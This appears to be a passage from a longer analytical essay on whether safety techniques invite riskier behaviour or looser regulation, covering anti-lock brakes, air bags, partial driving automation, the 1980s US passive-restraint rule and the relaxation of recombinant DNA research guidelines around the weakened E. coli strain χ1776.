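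To test whether this happened on real roads, Mazzae and colleagues set up cameras and laser speed guns on bridges over four Ohio highways. They looked up the number plates of nearly 10,000 passing vehicles to see which had anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The researchers concluded that the brakes weren't making people drive more dangerously.

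That conclusion goes a little too far, since the guns measured speed and the Oslo drivers had changed their following distance. But a telephone survey from the same research programme gives good reason to doubt that complacency was the main problem. Many drivers didn't know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18 per cent didn't know whether their car had them, so they couldn't have relaxed because of them. Some drivers made the more dangerous mistake of taking their foot off the pedal when it began to vibrate. TRL, a British transport research organisation, suggested that some older men and women couldn't get the full benefit of the brakes even when they understood them. A technique can therefore disappoint because people use it badly, even if they keep up their other precautions, and a researcher who looked only at crash totals would mistake this for moral hazard.

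### Air bags

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers instead of whole states. They studied 1,307 people in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when air bags were spreading but were not yet compulsory, and 271 of them switched to a car with an air bag. Safety-conscious people were more likely to buy such a car, which could make air bags look better than they are, so the researchers adjusted for this.

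Winston and his colleagues found no significant effect of air bags or anti-lock brakes on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. Their results don't establish this, and nobody measured how fast these people drove. The researchers estimated that air bags reduced the chance of a visible injury or worse by roughly 20 per cent, but the standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 70 per cent to a rise of about 30. The original sample contained only 16 accidents that serious.

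Even the best estimate does not clearly show how far drivers offset the safety benefit of air bags. Winston and colleagues report in one place that engineers expected the first air bags to cut injuries by 20 per cent, which would mean that drivers offset none of the benefit. In a footnote they put the prediction at up to 40 per cent, which would mean that drivers offset about half.

An earlier study reported a stronger effect. According to Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996), the economists Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner found that drivers of cars with air bags got into more accidents and caused more of them. Hoffer and another economist later questioned the result because the data included rental cars, whose drivers may behave differently.

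| Study | Comparison | Implied offset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | Actual US deaths and a projection | About 100% | Depends on the projection, and counts safety that people would have bought anyway |
| Robertson, 1981 | Regulated and unregulated vehicles | None found | Owners of newer cars may drive differently |
| Cohen and Einav, 2003 | States before and after belt laws | About 13%, possibly zero | Counts only deaths outside cars |
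| Munich taxis, 1980s | Drivers randomly given anti-lock brakes | About 100% | One group of professional drivers |
| Winston and colleagues, 2006 | Drivers with and without air bags | None, or about half | Very few serious accidents |

The seat-belt evidence deserves the most weight because it covers the whole country, measures deaths and held up in a second analysis with 22 more years of data. It suggests that belts change how people drive only slightly. The Munich result suggests that better brakes change it a lot. Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes and learn how much later they can brake, whereas a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

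### Partial driving automation

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, lets a car steer, brake and keep its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The driver's attention is the most important precaution with this technology and the hardest to keep up.

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, reported on 20 volunteers who had driven cars with driver assistance for a month. The volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. In 2024 the IIHS published a study of 14 people who triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention while driving more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel,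 and they learned how long they could go before the next warning. Like people who approve almost every request from an AI agent, they did what the safeguard required without necessarily supervising the machine.

These studies are small, and some volunteers may have looked away only when the road was empty. But even without a new advertisement, people became less attentive as they got used to a system that worked most of the time.

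In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American motorists' research charity, tested how 90 people responded to different descriptions of the same partial automation system. Researchers told half of them that it was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. They told the others that it was called "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits. Forty-two per cent of the first group said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11 per cent of the second. This is direct evidence that a promise can create a false sense of security, although an opinion about a name isn't the same as careless driving. The name and the briefing also changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

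Regulators have reached a similar view of Autopilot. In April 2024, after reviewing hundreds of crashes, NHTSA reported a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of the system was misleading. Neither agency could calculate how many crashes the name had caused, because the drivers had also had months to get used to the system.

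It is doubtful that partial automation reduces crashes. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevented. Either it adds little protection or drivers' inattention cancels out the protection it adds, and it is impossible to tell which from crash totals.

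Automatic emergency braking gives much better results. A 2025 analysis by a partnership of carmakers and the US government found that cars with it rear-ended the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. It brakes only when a crash is close, so drivers seldom notice it and can't leave the driving to it. In April 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring it on new cars from 2029. Officials who saw evidence that the technique worked made the law stricter, as they had tried to do with carbon capture.

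### A standard that would lapse if states passed belt laws

In the 1970s, when few Americans wore seat belts, federal officials wanted cars to protect people even if they did nothing, an approach called "passive restraint". Carmakers could choose between air bags and automatic belts, which close around the passenger when the door shuts. An earlier requirement had kept most 1974 cars from starting until the people in front fastened their belts. Drivers hated it so much that Congress banned it the same year.

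In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to install passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year, starting with larger cars in 1982. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But by 1981 carmakers planned to fit about 99 per cent of their cars with automatic belts, most of which a passenger could unhook once and never use again.

In October 1981, under President Reagan, the agency rescinded the standard. It argued that nobody could be sure the detachable belts would raise belt use enough to justify a cost of about a billion dollars. The car industry was also losing money and selling fewer cars, and the administration had promised to relieve it of regulation. Officials dropped the rule because they doubted a safety technique, and they also had economic reasons to drop it, so this doesn't look like political moral hazard.

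State Farm, an insurance company, sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring air bags. If carmakers had chosen a poor way to comply, the obvious remedy was to exclude that option, but the agency had abandoned the whole standard without explaining why. By five votes to four, the Court also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The justices didn't order a new rule, but they made the agency justify its decision with evidence. Legislators who let an AI bill die don't have to justify that decision to a court.

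In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transport secretary, brought the requirement back. Carmakers had to fit passive restraints to 10 per cent of new cars in the 1987 model year, rising to all of them in the 1990 model year. But the requirement would lapse if, by 1 April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed belt-use laws that met federal conditions. The conditions included a fine of at least $25 and a provision that let courts reduce the damages awarded to crash victims who hadn't worn a belt.

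Dole openly offered to exchange one safety measure for another. Carmakers understood the offer at once and spent tens of millions of dollars campaigning for state belt laws through an organisation called Traffic Safety Now. In the AI cases, officials rarely admitted to such a trade, and SB 813 was the clearest exception.

The exchange was more reasonable than it may look. Belt laws had already worked in Europe and Australia, and new ones could protect people in old cars immediately, while air bags would take more than a decade to spread as people replaced their cars. Cohen and Einav found that weaker laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and stronger ones by about 22, and that each percentage point saved 136 lives a year. At that rate, laws covering two-thirds of the population would have saved roughly 1,000 to 2,000 lives a year. NHTSA's more optimistic forecast for belts would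 put the range at about 1,850 to 3,700. For comparison, the agency estimated that frontal air bags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, when most cars had them.

However, the clause counted belt laws rather than belt use, so a state could have helped to cancel the national requirement even if its police ignored the law. People in the remaining third of the country would have lost passive restraints without getting a belt law in return. FEMA's all-or-nothing exemption for land behind levees has a similar fault.

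The clause never took effect. By the deadline, according to the dates Cohen and Einav list, 31 states and the District of Columbia had belt laws in force. They held more than four-fifths of the population, easily enough to trigger the clause if every law had counted. But many of the laws didn't meet the federal conditions, often because the fines were too low or the courts couldn't reduce damages. Some legislators wanted both protections and deliberately wrote laws that wouldn't meet the conditions.

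The passive-restraint requirement therefore survived. Many carmakers first met it with automatic belts, which customers disliked. Dole's rule had given carmakers extra credit for air bags during the phase-in, and in 1988 Chrysler, once a leading opponent, announced it would make driver's air bags standard. Buyers began to ask for them. In 1991, after most of the industry's reasons for resisting had gone, Congress required air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

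The clause invited states to replace air bags with belt laws, but it helped the country get both. It gave rich carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws, and its conditions kept weak laws from cancelling the federal rule. New York's legislature had passed its law before Dole announced the clause, so some states would have acted without it, but the carmakers' campaign probably hastened many of the others. This crowding in depended partly on luck, because air bags might have arrived much later if states had copied a model law that met the conditions.

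### Lives lost to delay and to careless driving

The drivers' reaction and the officials' retreat can be compared by counting deaths. The 1977 standard would have covered all new cars from the 1984 model year, but Dole's covered them only from the 1990 model year, six years later. If air bags eventually save 2,800 lives a year, delaying each year's benefit by six years would mean about 17,000 more deaths in total. Most of those deaths would come after the six-year delay ended, because cars sold without air bags stay on the road for years.

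If drivers with air bags offset 13 per cent of the benefit by driving less carefully, as estimated for seat belts, about 360 of the 2,800 lives saved each year would be lost, and the total would take 46 years to match the number lost to the delay. If they offset half the benefit, it would take 12 years. Delaying a rule removes all of its benefit for a limited time, while careless driving removes part of it every year for as long as people have the device.

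The figure of 17,000 is probably too high, because carmakers in 1981 were planning to fit detachable belts to nearly all their cars, and many passengers would have unhooked them. If those belts had saved only a tenth as many lives as air bags, the delay would have led to about 1,700 deaths. If drivers had offset 13 per cent of the benefit of air bags, that would have led to as many deaths in less than five years.

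Depending on which plausible assumptions we use, the political retreat did either far more damage than the drivers did or less. It is even harder to call that damage political moral hazard, because officials in 1981 cited doubts about a safety device and the cost to a struggling industry, and nobody had announced a new technique that made the old rule seem unnecessary. The 1984 clause did offer to drop a rule in return for another safety measure, but its conditions were never met, so the offer produced no offset.

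## Weakened bacteria and the rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA could escape and spread disease, and in 1975 they promised safer strains that would be too weak to live outside a laboratory. By 1982 Congress had given up on passing a law to regulate the research, and the government had lifted most of its restrictions. Officials may have trusted the promise too much, which would be political moral hazard. Or the change may have been warranted relaxation, because researchers learned during the same years that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

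### An experiment that alarmed other biologists

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how fear of recombinant DNA research began. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. In 1971 Paul Berg's team at Stanford was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one of his students hoped to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, because nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus could give people cancer.

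In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The committee had no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

Until then, many molecular biologists had been casual about germs. Fredrickson recalls that they handled viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes plugged with cotton to protect their mouths. The alarm therefore made laboratories more careful than they had been before the technique existed.

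### The promise at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the work. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged them to add "biological containment" to the usual sealed rooms and safety cabinets. Researchers would disable the bacteria and the vectors (the small rings of DNA or viruses that carry foreign genes into the bacteria) so that an organism that escaped through human error would die. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, volunteered to build a suitable strain, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*.

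Berg and his fellow organisers wrote in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that special strains could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They said the strains would be available "in the near future" but gave no firm date.

The scientists agreed to resume lower-risk work with existing strains, but most experiments with DNA from mammals and birds had to wait for the promised bacteria, whose growth outside the laboratory had to be "demonstrably restricted". Researchers also had to test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. The organisers specified in advance that laboratories could relax some of their physical precautions if the tests went well.

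Some participants thought even this was too strict. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without imposing detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Her question was fair, because nobody had yet built the weakened strain or measured the danger.

### How Curtiss disabled χ1776

Curtiss started with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, and gave it several weaknesses at once. The German culture collection DSMZ lists the nutrients that his strain, χ1776, can't make for itself (*DSM 3804*). One is diaminopimelic acid, which it needs to build its cell wall. Without it, a growing cell bursts. Another is thymine, a building block of DNA. Ultraviolet light, bile salts and traces of detergent also kill the strain easily.

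Weakening the bacteria was harder than scientists at Asilomar had expected. Early versions of the strain could survive without diaminopimelic acid by producing a sticky coat that held the cell together, so Curtiss had to remove that ability too. The strain, which he named after the American bicentennial of 1976, was approved more than a year after the conference.

The many defects were meant to make recovery unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cell in a million regains a given lost ability by mutation. If a cell needs to regain two such abilities and the mutations are independent, only one in a million million will do so. But bacteria also exchange genes, so a cell could regain more than one ability at once by picking up several working genes from a neighbour.

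Before certifying a strain for riskier experiments, NIH wanted tests showing that fewer than one cell in 100 million would let the foreign DNA escape, either by surviving or by transferring it to other organisms. χ1776 met this standard. Another group of researchers later put it in rodents with no gut bacteria to compete with it, and it still couldn't establish itself. Curtiss had delivered what he promised, at least under the conditions tested.

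The strain was less successful as a laboratory tool because it grew slowly and poorly rinsed glassware could kill it. Researchers who had to use it had good reason to hope that NIH would let them go back to ordinary K-12.

### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar agreement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (airlocks and showers), with three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant ordinary K-12, EK2 meant a weakened strain such as χ1776, and EK3 meant a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals or people.

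| Source of the foreign DNA | Usual requirement in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Simpler animals and plants | P2 with EK1 |

The rules explicitly allowed a laboratory working with human DNA to lower physical containment by one level if it raised biological containment by one level. This was more careful than the American exemption for land behind levees, because it reduced a precaution by a fixed amount instead of abolishing it.

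The guidelines were only partly binding. Scientists who broke them could lose their government grants, but private companies that paid for their own research had no duty to follow them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts another objection, from the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, that the agency funding most of this research should not also regulate it.

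### Why Congress passed no law

Congress became more interested in recombinant DNA after Asilomar, which suggests that the promise of weakened bacteria had not reassured it. Newspapers printed frightening stories about the conference, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Members of Congress introduced their main bills in 1977, when the weakened strain χ1776 already existed.

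Kennedy's bill was the strictest. As Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes it, a federal commission would license and inspect laboratories, and scientists who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000 a day. Six of the commission's 11 members would not be biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Paul Rogers led work on a milder bill in the House.

Many scientists at first wanted a federal law. Towns had begun to make their own rules, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for several months. Fields reports that researchers urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform national standards. They turned against the bills when they saw how much power Kennedy wanted to give the commission and that towns might still be free to add stricter rules.

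By then some of the evidence had changed too. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that several of the people who first raised the alarm now believed scientists could do the research in complete safety. Curtiss had also changed his mind. After Berg's committee called for a pause in 1974, he circulated a 16-page letter supporting it and proposing further restrictions. By 1977, according to the National Library of Medicine, he regarded experiments with ordinary K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to ease the rules for them. This view made his weakened strains less necessary, even though he had applied for a patent on them, later granted as *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*.

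Specialists in infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic, because the strain had lost many of the traits that harmful gut bacteria need. Some participants complained that the published summary went too far. The meeting had not ruled out that K-12 might pass foreign genes to hardier bacteria.

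That September, Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, circulated unpublished experiments in which bacterial cells had joined DNA from different species. He argued that what the laboratories were doing already happened in nature. Critics replied that he had created unusual conditions to get this result. Cohen was also named as an inventor on the Stanford and University of California patent for the basic method, although that doesn't make his results wrong.

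Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill the same month and cited Cohen's work as a reason. This is the best evidence of what persuaded a leading lawmaker, and Cohen's work concerned the original danger rather than χ1776. Fredrickson had also not given Congress the weakened strain as a reason to relax. In testimony recorded in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), he supported strict conditions until scientists understood the risks better.

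Lobbying is harder to separate from the evidence, because the lobbyists were often the scientists who had produced it. But according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a 2025 history, Watson, at least, had campaigned against any legislation since 1975, before the findings of 1977, and regretted his early support for the pause. A draft statement against the bills cited the rapid advance of knowledge and the absence of any sign of harm, and also warned of a costly bureaucracy.

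Universities also helped shape the House bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the section overriding local rules. Harley Staggers, who chaired the committee handling the bill, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. Rogers produced an alternative that restored the override, and it passed the committee in 1978. Neither the full House nor the Senate passed a bill.

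Harvard was therefore lobbying for a particular law at least part of the time. The dispute over local powers also gave Congress a reason not to act that was unrelated to how dangerous the bacteria were. As the fear faded, supporters of a bill had less to gain from settling the dispute.

### The uncertified vector in San Francisco

While Congress debated, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), broke the guidelines. Early in 1977 they were trying to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria, a step towards making human insulin. Axel Ullrich succeeded with a vector called pBR322, which NIH's advisory committee had approved but NIH had not yet certified for use.

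William Rutter, the head of Ullrich's department, discussed the problem with a senior NIH official by telephone, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified a different vector on 18 April, and Ullrich then repeated the work with it. On 23 May the university announced its success to the press without mentioning the first attempt.

The public learned about it in October from the magazine *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were surprised by how quickly the group had finished, given the strict rules, while a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar work. The suspicion was that the forbidden experiment had given UCSF a head start. Even if it hadn't, the team knew from its first success that the method worked.

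*Excerpt from Fredrickson's diary on a hearing with Adlai Stevenson III* (Fredrickson, 1977) describes the Senate hearing that followed in November. Senator Stevenson wanted to know why the university's safety committee had heard about the breach months late, and why NIH had learned the details only when a journalist called. The NIH official Rutter had phoned in March had forgotten the call. Stevenson told Rutter and his colleague Herbert Boyer that if Congress now imposed regulation, the two of them would have brought it on every other scientist.

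Competition and the confusion of approval with certification probably explain the breach better than personal moral hazard does. The apparent safety of χ1776 doesn't seem to have made anyone careless. The breach may not have increased the danger, because pBR322, which NIH didn't certify until that summer, was safer than the vector it had already certified. Still, outsiders could hardly be expected to trust scientists who decided for themselves which rules mattered.

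Fredrickson's diary shows that the incident shook him. "It's vain to place all hope in the behavior of scientists," he wrote. He decided that NIH had to either get a mild national law within six months or give up its attempt at self-regulation. But the bills lapsed, the guidelines continued, and UCSF received no serious punishment.

NIH acted more firmly in 1980, after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used recombinant DNA on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission. LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

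One hint of how weakened bacteria could have made researchers complacent comes from a drug company scientist quoted in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977). He preferred recombinant DNA to known germs because biological containment gave "more safety with less risk". But he was comparing hypothetical dangers with diseases that he knew could infect his staff, and he didn't mention dropping any other precaution.

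### How NIH loosened the guidelines

NIH had intended to revise the guidelines as knowledge improved, but the revision took longer than many scientists wanted. An overflow crowd attended a public meeting on relaxing the guidelines in December 1977 (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977, *Recombinant DNA*). Fredrickson writes that NIH did not substantively relax them until the end of 1978. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979.

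According to a note accompanying *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*, NIH greatly eased the requirements for experiments with K-12 because scientists increasingly believed that these experiments did not pose the dangers they had once feared. In early 1980 NIH went further and allowed most K-12 experiments at the lowest level of physical containment, so researchers no longer needed the weakened strain χ1776 for them.

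NIH therefore dropped much of its requirement to use weakened bacteria, along with the other precautions. This is strange if NIH relaxed its rules because it trusted the technique, since it would then have insisted that everyone use it.

Some scientists still thought NIH was moving too fast. In December 1979 a critic wrote to Fredrickson that the advisory committee was accepting hearsay as fact under pressure from an organised letter-writing campaign, and that each exemption would lead to demands for another. An original supporter of the 1974 pause took the opposite view, explaining that his group had worried about many strains of *E. coli* and about vectors that could spread between bacteria, and that K-12 with a weak vector was a much narrower case.

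NIH did not simply give scientists what they wanted. According to Walters, it expanded the committee in late 1978 to include more people from outside science. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar proposed making the remaining guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, loosened the guidelines further but kept them compulsory for government-funded researchers.

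### A promise that bought time, or evidence that arrived in time

The case for political moral hazard begins in 1975. By promising weakened strains, the scientists at Asilomar could end their pause in research and present a plan before Congress had one. NIH turned the plan into guidelines that did not cover companies, and those guidelines later made a law seem less urgent. Kennedy then abandoned his bill because of unpublished work by a scientist with a stake in the field. NIH scientists did not yet have results from an important test of the danger, in which they put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into bacteria to find out whether mice would become infected. They published the results in March 1979, after the bills had failed and NIH had made the first major loosening of its guidelines. Mice that swallowed the live bacteria did not become infected, but some forms of the purified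 DNA could still infect mice.

The case that NIH was right to relax its rules rests on the order in which it changed them. The agency began with strict conditions, waited for the weakened strain before allowing much of the riskier work, and held public meetings before each major change. It relaxed the rules first for the strain scientists knew best and kept tighter controls on dangerous organisms. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

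These explanations fit different decisions. NIH's treatment of K-12 was largely warranted, though some of the evidence arrived late. Congress's decision is harder to defend on evidence alone, because the findings about K-12 left open some questions about other organisms and about companies outside the guidelines. But χ1776 itself seems to have had little influence on that decision. Scientists' claims about ordinary K-12, their lobbying and the quarrel over local powers mattered more.

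No known disaster has come from this research, but that is weaker evidence for relaxing the rules than it may seem. Fredrickson refused to count it when he judged Asilomar, because the people there could not have known it. If recombinant DNA research had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster every year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would still have been 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Someone who began by thinking that this risk and complete harmlessness were equally likely should, after 20 years without a disaster, put the chance of harmlessness at only about 60 per cent.

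Precautions could also have prevented a disaster, and a minor infection in a laboratory worker might have gone unnoticed. The absence of known harm under strict rules is therefore weak evidence about whether the rules were necessary.

The years after the rules were loosened provide more useful evidence. University of South Carolina's *E. coli strains and the NIH Guidelines* explains that work with K-12 is now usually exempt from the guidelines and recommends only the lowest level of physical containment. Researchers around the world have used the strain routinely under similar conditions for decades, and companies grow *E. coli* in large tanks to make insulin. If ordinary K-12 carrying foreign DNA were as dangerous as some people feared in 1974, such widespread use would probably have revealed it.

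That record supports NIH's decision about K-12, but it can't show that Congress had enough evidence in 1977 to drop its bills, since a legislature can act on poor evidence and be lucky. We also don't know what a law would have changed, because many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans to NIH's committee although the law didn't require it.
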